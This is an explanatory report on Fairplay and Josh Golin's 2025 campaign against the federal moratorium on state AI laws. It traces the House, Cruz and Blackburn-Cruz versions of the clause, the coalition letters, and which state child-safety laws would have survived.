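# Josh Golin's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

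## What was the moratorium, and who is Josh Golin?

Josh Golin is the executive director of Fairplay, an American nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children and online products that harm them. In 2025, he and Fairplay helped lead a coalition against a proposed federal moratorium on state artificial intelligence laws. The moratorium, a clause in the Republican budget bill called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have stopped states and localities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the clause on May 22, 2025. Senators rewrote the clause several times in June, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

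For most of its history Fairplay was called the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, and its opponents were advertisers, toy makers and media companies. Its work moved online when advertising did. In 2018 it and other groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, that YouTube was collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. Google paid $170 million the next year to settle with the commission and New York State. This work already involved AI, because the software that picks a child's next video uses machine learning. In 2015 the group had also campaigned against Hello Barbie, a Mattel doll that recorded children's speech, sent it to remote servers and talked back. By 2025 companies were offering teenagers AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant.

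Fairplay's main goal in Congress is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Its lead Republican sponsor is Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Congress had not passed the bill in 2025, so child-safety advocates had more hope of action from the states, which a freeze on state laws directly threatened. The bill was still pending in May 2026, when Fairplay's *Chair Cruz Promises KOSA Passage This Year* (2026) describes Senator Ted Cruz making a surprise appearance at a rally of bereaved parents. Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had written the Senate's versions of the moratorium.

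### A ban inside a budget bill

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause lets Congress displace state law with federal law, which lawyers call preemption. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide sympathetic to the moratorium, classed it as express preemption because its wording explicitly forbade states to enforce certain laws. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a critical report for the liberal Center for American Progress, notes that preemption ordinarily replaces a state rule with a federal one. The moratorium was unusual because it would suspend state authority for a time without requiring any federal rule.

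As a separate bill, the ban would probably have needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, needs only a simple majority. Even so, Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, reports that the whole bill passed the Senate only 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

The Byrd rule keeps non-budget provisions out of reconciliation bills. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable to two of the rule's six tests, which require that a provision affect the federal budget and that this effect not be "merely incidental" to some other aim. The Senate parliamentarian advises on whether a provision complies with the rule. If it doesn't, it is removed from the bill unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule.

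The House version of the moratorium had little connection to the budget. It was in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI, but the money did not depend on what states did. Supporters could argue that a uniform national market would raise growth and therefore tax revenue, but that is close to an incidental effect. Most of Cruz's changes to the clause in June were attempts to strengthen its connection to the budget.

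### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), a draft dated May 11, would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The version that the House passed on May 22, which the U.S. Congress publishes as part of H.R. 1, changed "regulating" to "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" and required the systems to have "entered into interstate commerce". Both versions applied to existing laws as well as future ones because they barred enforcement.

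The definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system did not need to involve AI. It could be any computational process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a simplified output, "including a score, classification, or recommendation", and materially influenced or replaced a human decision. Critics read "recommendation" as covering social media feeds, so for a children's group the clause concerned much more than chatbots.

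Under the moratorium, states could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up its permits and procurement. They could also enforce laws that applied to everyone alike, such as consumer fraud laws, if those laws treated AI the same way as other systems doing a comparable job. Fees had to be reasonable and based on cost. The House added an exemption to the committee's draft for any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty". A state law that specifically restricted AI and carried only civil penalties was not exempt.

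The moratorium also had a drafting problem. The text set three conditions for exempting a state law, covering its purpose, requirements and fees, and joined them with "and". Read literally, this meant a law had to meet all three, so an ordinary fraud statute would not have been exempt, because its main purpose is not to help AI. Frazier and Thierer treated the conditions as separate exceptions, which is almost certainly what the drafters meant. But a company resisting a state lawsuit would have had no reason to accept that reading, and as Alvarez observes, private parties could have gone to court to enforce the moratorium.

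### Cruz's broadband condition

Cruz's committee released its own version on June 5. The text, reproduced in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), put the moratorium in the statute governing the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42.5 billion for extending internet service. Cruz added $500 million to the program, allowed states to spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and barred new commitments of BEAD money to any state that enforced a forbidden law. This gave the parliamentarian a spending condition to review, but the ban still covered every state eligible for BEAD, whether or not it took more money. The new version kept the ten-year term but dropped the exemption for criminal penalties and the "same manner" test for generally applicable laws.

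The parliamentarian cleared the provision on June 21, according to CFO Dive. Two days later, Axios (2025) reported that the approved text had replaced the word "moratorium" with "temporary pause". Cruz published the revision on June 25. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described an "optional $500 million state AI program" that would not affect a participating state's technology-neutral laws, including consumer protection and intellectual property laws.

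The revised pause applied to states receiving money made available under "this section", so whether it was optional depended on what those two words meant. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that they meant the entire BEAD statute, and therefore all $42.45 billion. Her paper *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* uses Utah as an example. The federal government had committed $317 million to the state, but Utah had not yet committed that money to the companies that would build the networks. On her reading, the new text blocked that step until Utah certified that it was complying with the pause, even if Utah wanted none of the new $500 million. Utah already had a law requiring businesses to disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI.

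The Center for American Progress read the text the same way in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). It also noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, praised the bill for ending "the chaos of 50 different state laws". An optional program could do that only if every state opted in.

Later events supported this reading. According to the Center, Bloomberg reported on June 26 that the parliamentarian had told Cruz the revised pause might break the rules after all and had advised him to rewrite it. The June 27 draft addressed nearly every passage the Center had objected to and narrowed the condition to the new $500 million.

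### The Blackburn-Cruz text

Blackburn had opposed the ten-year version, partly for the sake of Tennessee's recording artists, whom a 2024 state law protects against AI imitations of their voices. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* reported that she announced an agreement with Cruz on Sunday, June 29. The agreed text, which her office published as *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause to five years and applied it only to states that accepted part of the new $500 million.

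A state that declined the money could therefore enforce any AI law it liked. If a state took new money and then broke the pause, the federal government could "deobligate", or take back, "grant funds awarded" to it, and the text did not limit those funds to the new money. On a literal reading, a state could have risked its whole broadband grant for a small share of $500 million.

The agreement also named examples of generally applicable laws that states could keep enforcing: those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. Such laws had to pass a burden test, which required them to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" and in a way that reasonably served their broader purposes. The text did not define an undue burden or specify what the burden had to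 be disproportionate to. The agreement also did not restore the criminal-penalty exemption.

Supporters and critics immediately disagreed about how far the qualification weakened the list's protections. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* held that the list only spelled out what the general exemption already protected. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a legal commentary published on the night of the announcement, concluded that the test applied to every law on the list and would produce a great deal of litigation. The deal lasted about a day and a half.

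| Version | Duration | Who is bound | State laws that survive | Consequence of enforcing a barred law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | 10 years | Every state and locality | Laws that help AI; generally applicable laws that treat AI like comparable systems; provisions with criminal penalties | Courts could block enforcement |
| Cruz, June 5 | 10 years | Every state eligible for BEAD | Laws that help AI; generally applicable laws | As above, plus loss of BEAD money |
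| Cruz, June 25 | 10 years | Takers of the new $500 million, by Cruz's account; all BEAD states, by Cantwell's | Generally applicable laws, still without a criminal exemption | Loss of BEAD money, in dispute how much |
| Blackburn-Cruz, June 29–30 | 5 years | States that take any of the new $500 million | Laws that help AI; generally applicable laws, with named examples, subject to the burden test | Loss of grant funds, arguably beyond the new money |

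### The case for a pause

Business groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported the clause, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). The Club for Growth, a conservative group, also endorsed it. Supporters mainly argued that a developer usually releases one model to the whole country, so a strict rule in one large state can determine how the product works everywhere, including in states whose voters had no say. Cruz wrote in a one-page summary, quoted in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025), that no single state should set AI rules for the entire country.

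Frazier and Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. If just two passed, New York's proposed Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and an Illinois bill on safety protocols, they argued that developers would have to file separate reports in each state and undergo regular outside audits. Large companies could afford this, but startups might not be able to. In their view, the public would still have protection during a pause because fraud, civil rights and product liability law would continue to apply to AI. They added that Congress had overridden state rules without writing replacements before, on airline fares and routes in 1978 and on internet access taxes in 1998.

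Most bills never become law, though R Street's later defense of the compromise called the thousand bills "over 1,000 AI-related laws". *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (Fung, 2025), written for the center-left Progressive Policy Institute, offers a better measure, reporting that 26 states had passed some kind of AI law by spring 2025. Fung considered none of these laws comprehensive, though Colorado's 2024 act, which requires risk assessments for AI used in hiring, health care and housing, comes fairly close.

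Fung also made the most serious argument for acting early, based on the history of data privacy law. Twenty states now have comprehensive privacy laws. They differ on matters such as consent and whether individuals can sue, so a company cannot just follow the strictest one everywhere. Fung cites a 2022 estimate that privacy laws in all 50 states would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including over $200 billion for small businesses. Nobody had produced a comparable estimate for AI. Each new state privacy law also gave more members of Congress a home-state law to defend. A federal privacy bill failed in 2022, when five states had laws, after Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Governor Gavin Newsom objected that it would weaken California's. Another failed in 2024, when 18 states had them. Americans in the remaining states still have no general privacy law.

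On this account, a pause protects Congress's chance to write a national law before states become committed to their own. The privacy record partly supports Fung, but the objection that mattered in 2022 came from California, and one strong state law might have been enough to provoke it. The argument also holds only if Congress uses the time, and no version of the moratorium contained a national AI law or set a date for one. For that reason, Fung thought ten years was "far too long" and wanted a three-year pause, passed as ordinary legislation, to give members a deadline.

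## What did Golin and Fairplay do to stop it?

Fairplay fought the moratorium mainly by helping to lead two coalition letters to Congress, one on the eve of the House vote and one a few days before the Senate's. The House voted on May 22, 2025, eight days after the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its budget text. Parents who campaign alongside Fairplay also made public appeals. Golin ran the organization throughout, but other people spoke for it.

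### The letter before the House vote

Neither Fairplay nor ParentsSOS, its partner network of bereaved parents, signed the first large protest letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, sent it to the House on May 19 with about 140 signatures, many of them from labor unions, civil rights groups, consumer advocates and artists' organizations. The letter was mostly about AI in hiring, housing, health care and policing, and it listed chatbots' sexual conversations with minors as one of several examples of harm.

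Two days later, Fairplay and three groups that had signed the Demand Progress letter led a separate letter about children. The three were Common Sense Media, which reviews films, games and apps for parents; Encode, an AI policy group founded by students; and the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group. In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2025) counted 77 organizations in the coalition.

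The groups asked congressional leaders to oppose the House provision. They wrote that it would wipe out "all existing and future state AI laws" without new federal protections to replace them, leaving AI companies with "no rules, no accountability, and total control". They expected it to block state bills on sexualized AI companions, social media recommendation algorithms and whistleblower protections.

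Each of the four lead groups supplied a statement for the announcement. Fairplay's came from its policy counsel, Haley Hinkle, who called it "outrageous" for Congress to give up its responsibility for regulating AI and also stop the states from acting. Hinkle added that children were already facing risks from AI and that "we cannot wait a decade to take action to protect kids and teens". James Steyer, founder and head of Common Sense Media, objected that the clause was policy and did not belong in a budget bill.

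Sam Hiner, the executive director of the Young People's Alliance, argued that a ban on state rules would give technology companies "all the leverage to stop federal legislation". In his view, companies free of state laws would have less reason to accept a federal one. This contradicts Fung's argument that a pause would help Congress write a national law. Nobody could prove either prediction, but the House text made Hiner's more plausible, because it would have given the industry ten years without most state AI rules whether or not Congress acted.

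The House passed the bill the next day with the moratorium still in it.

### Pressure on the Senate

In June the campaign moved to the Senate, where opponents had more time and the bill's text kept changing. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) announced a petition on June 17 and credited the effort to Common Sense, four other named groups and "other nonprofit organizations". Fairplay was not named. On June 25 Fairplay asked its supporters to send messages to Congress.

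Demand Progress wrote to the Senate the same day, saying there was "no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable". As before, Common Sense, Encode and the Young People's Alliance signed the letter, but Fairplay and ParentsSOS did not.

Fairplay's second letter followed on June 27. The same four groups led it, and the coalition had grown to about 140 signers. They asked the Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader to strike the moratorium from the bill.

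The groups reused much of the wording from the May letter but made their central claim slightly more careful. They now said the moratorium would wipe out "virtually all" state AI laws instead of all of them, and would block "AI-specific protections" instead of any AI-related legislation. They acknowledged that Cruz's newest draft tied the pause to the new $500 million, but warned that a state taking any of this money could still lose its original broadband grant.

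Encode was less careful in its June 28 press release, which quoted the May letter as though it were the new one (Encode AI, 2025). Anyone relying on the release would have thought the coalition was still asking Congress to oppose the House committee's text.

Senator Blackburn published the June 27 letter on her Senate website. According to Encode, she shared it on June 28 and cited the number of high school students who knew a victim of AI-generated sexual images. "We must stand with them," she wrote of the organizations opposing the moratorium. She announced her compromise with Cruz the next day.

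### A broader coalition

The June 27 signers came from both sides of American politics. The NAACP, the American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, signed alongside three conservative groups that had signed neither of Demand Progress's letters. These were the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council, both Christian organizations, and the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage. A letter about children could attract organizations that might never have joined a campaign built around unions and civil rights.

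Many other signers worked against trafficking and sexual exploitation, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an anti-pornography group formerly called Morality in Media. Three days before the letter, NCOSE's *Senate Must Reject AI Moratorium in Budget Bill* (2025) had called the moratorium "a Trojan horse" that would end state efforts against AI-driven exploitation. The American Psychological Association's advocacy arm, the school superintendents' association and several foundations named after children who had died also signed. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance, which works to get more people online, had a direct interest in the broadband money.

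The number of signers is a poor measure of how many people the coalition represented. Its list included national organizations with large memberships, but also a Substack newsletter for Christian parents, small local ministries and a few entries that seem to be individuals. Some signers would also have had a professional reason to oppose a federal law that gave companies a new defense in court. The American Association for Justice represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center sues technology companies for injured families.

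### The letter without Fairplay

The coalition had less than a day to respond to the Blackburn-Cruz text. On Monday, June 30, more than 130 organizations wrote to Senate leaders and members, asking them again to strike the moratorium. They objected mainly to the burden test, which they said would leave child-safety laws open to challenge in court despite the text's stated protection for them. They also told senators not to be reassured by the cut from ten years to five, because temporary federal bans can become permanent. In their haste, they still warned elsewhere in the letter that states would be tied down "for a decade".

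Common Sense, Encode and the Young People's Alliance led this letter too. The fourth lead group this time was Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy. Fairplay is not on the published list of signers, although ParentsSOS is. The NAACP, the American Federation of Teachers, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Institute for Family Studies signed again, and Demand Progress joined them.

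| Date (2025) | Led by | Sent to | Signers | Fairplay signed | ParentsSOS signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Demand Progress | House leaders and members | About 140 | No | No |
| May 21 | Common Sense, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | Congressional leaders | 77 | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| June 25 | Demand Progress | Senate leaders and members | About 140 | No | No |
| June 27 | Common Sense, Encode, Fairplay, Young People's Alliance | Leaders of both chambers | About 140 | Yes | Yes |
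| June 30 | Common Sense, Encode, Young People's Alliance, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Senate leaders and members | Over 130 | No | Yes |

There is no known public explanation for Fairplay's absence, and no known Fairplay statement on the compromise before the vote. That day, Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee collected reactions in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. They quoted twelve organizations individually, including several that had signed the letter, but not Fairplay. Opponents of the deal chose these quotes, so Fairplay may have commented elsewhere. In its quoted statement, Common Sense complained that the new text "was developed without our input", which shows that Blackburn and Cruz had not consulted every leader of the coalition.

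Fairplay criticized a similar exemption in its *Statement* (2025) of December 12, on President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. It said technology companies had tried "just this year" to put preemption into a must-pass bill by arguing that it exempted child safety laws. In Fairplay's view, that proposal would still have overridden state limits on addictive algorithms and state protections for children's data. The description fits the Blackburn-Cruz text, but Fairplay did not name the bill, and its criticism in December does not establish its position on June 30. Fairplay's absence from the letter did not lead to a lasting break with the coalition, since it was a lead signer of a July letter against reviving the moratorium.

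### The parents' appeals

ParentsSOS calls itself "an educational initiative formed by bereaved families" in *Survivor Parents Skewer OpenAI CEO for Harassing Family of Dead Teen*, a press release on Fairplay's website. It works closely with Fairplay but signs letters and issues statements in its own name, so its signature on the June 30 letter does not count as Fairplay's.

Its most prominent appeal during the Senate debate was an article by Jennie DeSerio, a founding member according to the note beneath it. Fox News published the article on June 30, putting the case against the moratorium before a largely conservative audience. DeSerio wrote that her 16-year-old son, Mason, had searched TikTok for positive affirmations after a painful breakup. By her account, TikTok's algorithm instead sent him videos urging suicide and self-harm, and he took his own life in November 2022.

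DeSerio argued that the moratorium would stop states from protecting other children against such algorithms. She thought it would halt or limit Florida's law on minors' access to harmful material online, New York's on addictive feeds and Utah's on minors' social media accounts. She asked every member of Congress to act "before another child dies due to online harms" by supporting the bipartisan amendment to remove the clause.

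Mason's death involved a social media feed, not a chatbot, so DeSerio's case against an AI bill depended on reading "automated decision system" to include such feeds. Her article addressed the earlier versions of the proposal and did not mention the changes that Blackburn and Cruz had announced the day before, including the qualified exemption for child online safety laws.

Other parents were available to the press that day. In *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's notice about the June 30 letter, MacKenzie offered to put reporters in touch with "one of the many parent survivors" campaigning against the moratorium. So the parents' stories were part of the wider coalition's press work as well as Fairplay's.

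After the vote, ParentsSOS called the result a major victory and thanked Blackburn in particular. The following week, in ParentsSOS's *Last week, the Senate helped American families protect their kids online*, the parents also thanked Senators Susan Collins, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey for sponsoring the amendment. The group's main goal was a federal law, but the parents explained that they had fought so hard for the states because, until Congress passed KOSA, "state laws are all we have". They asked the four senators to pass the bill that session.

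DeSerio and ParentsSOS both overstated one part of this argument when they claimed that Congress had passed nothing to protect children online in more than 25 years. Steyer had been more accurate in May, when he said that Congress had passed "only one AI safety law", probably the Take It Down Act, which Trump had signed two days earlier. The act requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated images and images of minors.

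### What Golin himself said

Golin is not known to have made any public statement about the moratorium in his own name in May, June or July 2025. In the May 21 announcement, Common Sense and the Young People's Alliance quoted their chief executives or directors, while Fairplay quoted Hinkle. As executive director, Golin was responsible for Fairplay's positions. But no known public record shows whether he drafted the letters, recruited signers or met senators, so the case against the moratorium is best attributed to Fairplay under his direction.

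Golin had, however, worked for a state law earlier that year. The Vermont Legislature's *S.69 (Act 63)* (2025) lists him as a witness at a February 21 state senate committee hearing on an age-appropriate design code, a type of law that requires companies to consider children's interests when they design online products. Representatives of two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, were also on the witness list. The bill later became law. Golin's appearance shows that he was asking states to regulate technology companies three months before House Republicans introduced the moratorium, but not what he thought of the moratorium itself.

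Fairplay's December statement on Trump's executive order did not name a speaker either. Golin's earliest known statement in his own name on a federal proposal to limit state AI laws came almost a year after the Senate vote. In Fairplay's *Statement* (2026) of June 4, he responded to a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. He said that American families needed Congress to protect children from the dangers of AI, and that the draft "falls well short of that need".

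## Would the moratorium have wiped out state protections for children?

Fairplay and its allies argued that Congress had passed almost nothing to protect children from AI, while the states had begun to act. They said the moratorium would stop states from enforcing existing and future AI laws, and Congress would put nothing in their place, so children would lose the protection they had.

Most of the premises are matters of fact. KOSA passed the Senate 91–3 in the previous Congress, as Cruz notes in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, but it did not become law. Blackburn said that Congress had proved incapable of passing online protections, The Hill reports. By late June 2025, 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted more than 75 AI measures that year, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025), though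 that count includes AI measures of every kind. The moratorium covered both existing and future laws, as the National Retail Federation, a supporter, acknowledged in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. No version contained federal AI rules.

The conclusion that the moratorium would have wiped out state protections for children is less certain, because it rests on a reading of the text. It depends on which state laws "regulate" AI, how courts would have applied the exemptions, and how much protection children would still have had from laws that were not about AI.

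### The evidence of harm

In its June 27 letter, the coalition said that 15% of high school students had "reported knowing a classmate" victimized by AI-generated sexual images. The figure comes from *In Deep Trouble*, a 2024 survey report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. The percentage is right, but the survey question covered sexual deepfakes of anyone associated with the student's school, including teachers and students the respondent had only heard about. The coalition added that the figure represented "millions of kids". That is a fair estimate of how many students knew of such an image, but not of how many were victims, because many students at one school may have known of the same image.

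The coalition supported its claims about AI companions by linking to a Wall Street Journal article on sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots and to Common Sense's own safety recommendations. It linked to Amnesty International's 2023 research on TikTok for its claims about social media feeds. These sources are good evidence that the products could expose a child to harm, but they don't show how often that happened. The coalition also blamed recommendation algorithms for a "generational mental health crisis", a causal claim that researchers still dispute.

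None of this evidence shows that a state law had prevented the harm, or that the moratorium would have blocked that law. Showing either requires examining the laws.

### Which laws were at risk

The most systematic analysis came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which later helped lead the June 30 letter. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, Haykel (2025) examined how the House text and Cruz's June 5 version would affect 16 state laws. Haykel thought the moratorium would likely void six, possibly void another eight, and probably leave two alone. All six in the "likely" group specifically targeted AI, including Colorado's act on high-risk systems and Utah's on chatbot disclosure.

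The three children's laws on the list were New York's on addictive feeds, Connecticut's on minors' data and Utah's on social media design. All three were rated "possible". Haykel thought that the moratorium's plain wording could cover them, but that they did not seem to be its intended target. The organization behind the rating opposed the moratorium and had little reason to understate the danger, so the rating is good evidence that "wipe out" was too strong for laws on social media.

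### Vermont's Kids Code

Vermont's law, for which Golin had appeared as a witness, shows how one act could contain both rules the moratorium would have left in place and rules it could have blocked. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code* (2025) requires online businesses to avoid designs that cause minors reasonably foreseeable emotional distress or compulsive use. Businesses must give minors the most private settings by default, which stops unknown adults from messaging them, and may not send them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. They may not use a minor's personal data to select or rank media unless the minor has asked for it, for example by following an account. They must also publish what goes into their recommendation algorithms and how much each input counts.

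Under the House text, the privacy settings and the limit on notifications would very probably have survived, because they apply whether or not a service uses AI. The rules on recommendations were at greater risk. Vermont defines an algorithmic recommendation system as one that uses an algorithm to "select, filter, and arrange media", which is close to the moratorium's definition of an automated decision system. A company would still have had to show that its feed materially influenced or replaced a human decision. Vermont could have answered that its limit on using minors' data applied equally to a human editor. It would have had more trouble defending the disclosure rule, which applies only to algorithms.

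A company might have gone further and argued that one forbidden rule made the whole act unenforceable. The House text barred enforcement of "any law or regulation", and the copy in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) shows that only the criminal exemption expressly distinguished one provision from another. But neither side expected comparable laws to become entirely unenforceable. Frazier and Thierer thought general privacy laws would remain in force and only their AI-specific additions might be blocked. Cantwell's staff reached much the same view in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*.

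The June 5 version would have left Vermont in a similar position. Under the Blackburn-Cruz text, Vermont could have kept the whole law by declining the new money. If it took the money, it could have relied on two of the named exemptions. The law concerns child online safety and treats violations as unfair and deceptive acts, according to LegiPlex's *Vermont Senate Bill S0069* (2025). The recommendation rules would still have had to pass the burden test.

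The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Ungovr, a website that tracks internet laws. A ten-year moratorium starting in July 2025 would have delayed any of the law's rules it covered by eight and a half years, and a five-year moratorium would have delayed them by three and a half.

### New York's safeguards for AI companions

In May 2025, before the House vote, New York passed its law on AI companions, which protects users of every age. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours during it (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025).

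New York's law is the coalition's clearest example. It applies only to AI, so the state could hardly have called it generally applicable. Its penalties are civil, up to $15,000 a day according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*. The House exemption for criminal penalties therefore would not have covered it. New York could not have enforced the law under either the House text or the June 5 version.

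The Blackburn-Cruz text would not have affected the law if New York declined the money. If the state accepted the money, the text would almost certainly have blocked the law. The reference to child online safety would have done little to protect the law, because the text gave child online safety as an example of a generally applicable law.

The same reasoning applies to bills that states had not yet passed. Cantwell's staff listed a Minnesota proposal to keep minors off recreational companion chatbots and a North Carolina bill that would make chatbot companies owe their users a "duty of loyalty". California's companion law, due to take effect in January 2026, would have had the same problem. States had few chatbot protections in mid-2025, so the moratorium would have mainly affected future chatbot laws.

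### Criminal laws on AI-made sexual images of minors

By 2025 many states had made it a crime to create or share AI-generated sexual images of minors. Some had amended their general laws on child sexual abuse material, while others had created new offenses.

The House text would have left these offenses in place because they carry criminal penalties, but victims might have lost their right to sue. According to Haykel, prosecutors could still have used the criminal provision of a Virginia law on deepfakes used for fraud or defamation, but the moratorium might have voided the law's provision for civil lawsuits. So the 15% figure concerned a harm that states could still have prosecuted under the text that the coalition first opposed.

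Cruz removed the criminal exemption on June 5. A state would then have had to argue that its law was generally applicable or did not regulate AI at all. The second argument is fairly strong because, as Haykel noted, a court might distinguish regulating what AI produces from regulating the technology itself, and a ban on possessing an image concerns only the image. A general offense covering sexual images of children, however they were made, would probably have survived, but an offense written only for AI images would have been open to challenge by defendants.

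The Blackburn-Cruz text exempted laws on child sexual abuse material, again subject to the burden test. Cantwell's staff warned that the text could affect criminal laws on intimate images, because those laws might specifically burden the AI tools used to make the images. Elsewhere in the same release, they described election deepfake laws as unenforceable if they "do not impose criminal penalties". They appeared to be relying on the House exemption, which no longer applied.

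| State law | House text | Cruz, June 5 | Blackburn-Cruz text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont's Kids Code | Most survives; recommendation rules unclear | Most survives; recommendation rules unclear | Survives if Vermont declines the money; otherwise recommendation rules unclear |
| New York's AI companion law | Falls | Falls | Survives if New York declines the money; otherwise almost certainly falls |
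| Criminal law on AI-made sexual images of minors | Survives | Probably survives if part of a general offense; unclear if it covers only AI images | Survives if the state declines the money; otherwise probably survives, with a risk of litigation |

### What general laws would still have done

Supporters' best reply was that most of children's legal protection did not depend on AI laws. Frazier and Thierer argued that laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products would still cover AI. They cited a 2024 letter in which the Massachusetts attorney general advised that existing consumer protection laws applied to AI "just as they would in any other context". States could also write new technology-neutral laws. If the moratorium's wording was ambiguous, courts might apply the presumption against preemption, which favors leaving state powers intact.

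The largest child-safety cases of the time support this reply. Dozens of attorneys general were suing Meta, mostly under consumer protection laws that did not mention AI, over designs they alleged had addicted teenagers. Families were bringing their own cases against TikTok, Snapchat and Meta. Cantwell's office warned that the Blackburn-Cruz text would affect "thousands" of such lawsuits, but the pause barred enforcement by states and localities, so it is doubtful that it would have affected a parent's lawsuit at all.

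Under general laws, states would have kept much of their legal response to harm, but far less of their ability to set specific safety requirements in advance. A parent can sue over a defective chatbot after it has harmed a child, and an attorney general can act if a company has lied about the chatbot's safety, but neither can easily make every company build in a crisis referral beforehand. New York's law required one, and it is the kind of rule that the moratorium would most surely have stopped.

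### Would the burden test have undone the exemptions?

The Blackburn-Cruz text named child online safety, which seemed to address the coalition's concerns. The coalition replied that a law written to curb an algorithm burdens AI by design, so it could fail a test against "undue or disproportionate burden". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) likewise argued that many laws against AI-driven harms necessarily put a disproportionate burden on AI.

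An ambiguity in the grammar made the objection stronger. The list of exempt laws ended with "a body of common law", followed by the burden test. If the test applied only to common law, the child-safety laws were exempt without conditions. Arnold and Bullock thought a comma before the test strongly suggested that it covered the entire list. They added that a test for common law alone would have had little purpose, because common law is general by nature and was unlikely to burden AI disproportionately. They concluded that the text would probably not protect the laws Blackburn cared about.

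They also noticed that the test could leave some laws that did not mention AI with less protection than before. Earlier versions exempted generally applicable laws regardless of how heavily they affected AI. Under the new wording, a general law on data protection or facial recognition might lose its exemption if AI companies bore most of its costs.

R Street Institute rejected the critics' reading and expected states instead to stretch the exemption to regulate AI "without calling it such". There is a good legal argument for its position, since Congress would have had no reason to name child online safety if every effective law on the subject failed the test. A court could also have judged whether a burden was disproportionate by comparing it with the law's purpose, so a strict rule on feeds might have passed if children needed it. Cantwell's office claimed that states and parents would have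 to prove that a law was not too burdensome, but the clause did not assign the burden of proof to anyone.

Neither side could know how courts would interpret the moratorium's exemption for "generally applicable" laws. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, December 2025) found very little agreement among experts about what the term meant and no past cases that settled it. Tennessee's law on voice imitation, for example, applies to any technology, but legislators plainly passed it because of AI. Vermont's recommendation rules are similarly hard to classify. The coalition was therefore right that the exemption was unreliable, but it went too far when it wrote that laws against algorithmic harms "fall outside" the exemption.

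### Could states have declined the money?

Under the last version, a state could avoid the moratorium by refusing its share of the $500 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* reports that Cruz's office had said the same of the June 25 draft, telling reporters that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed the conditions applied only to the new money.

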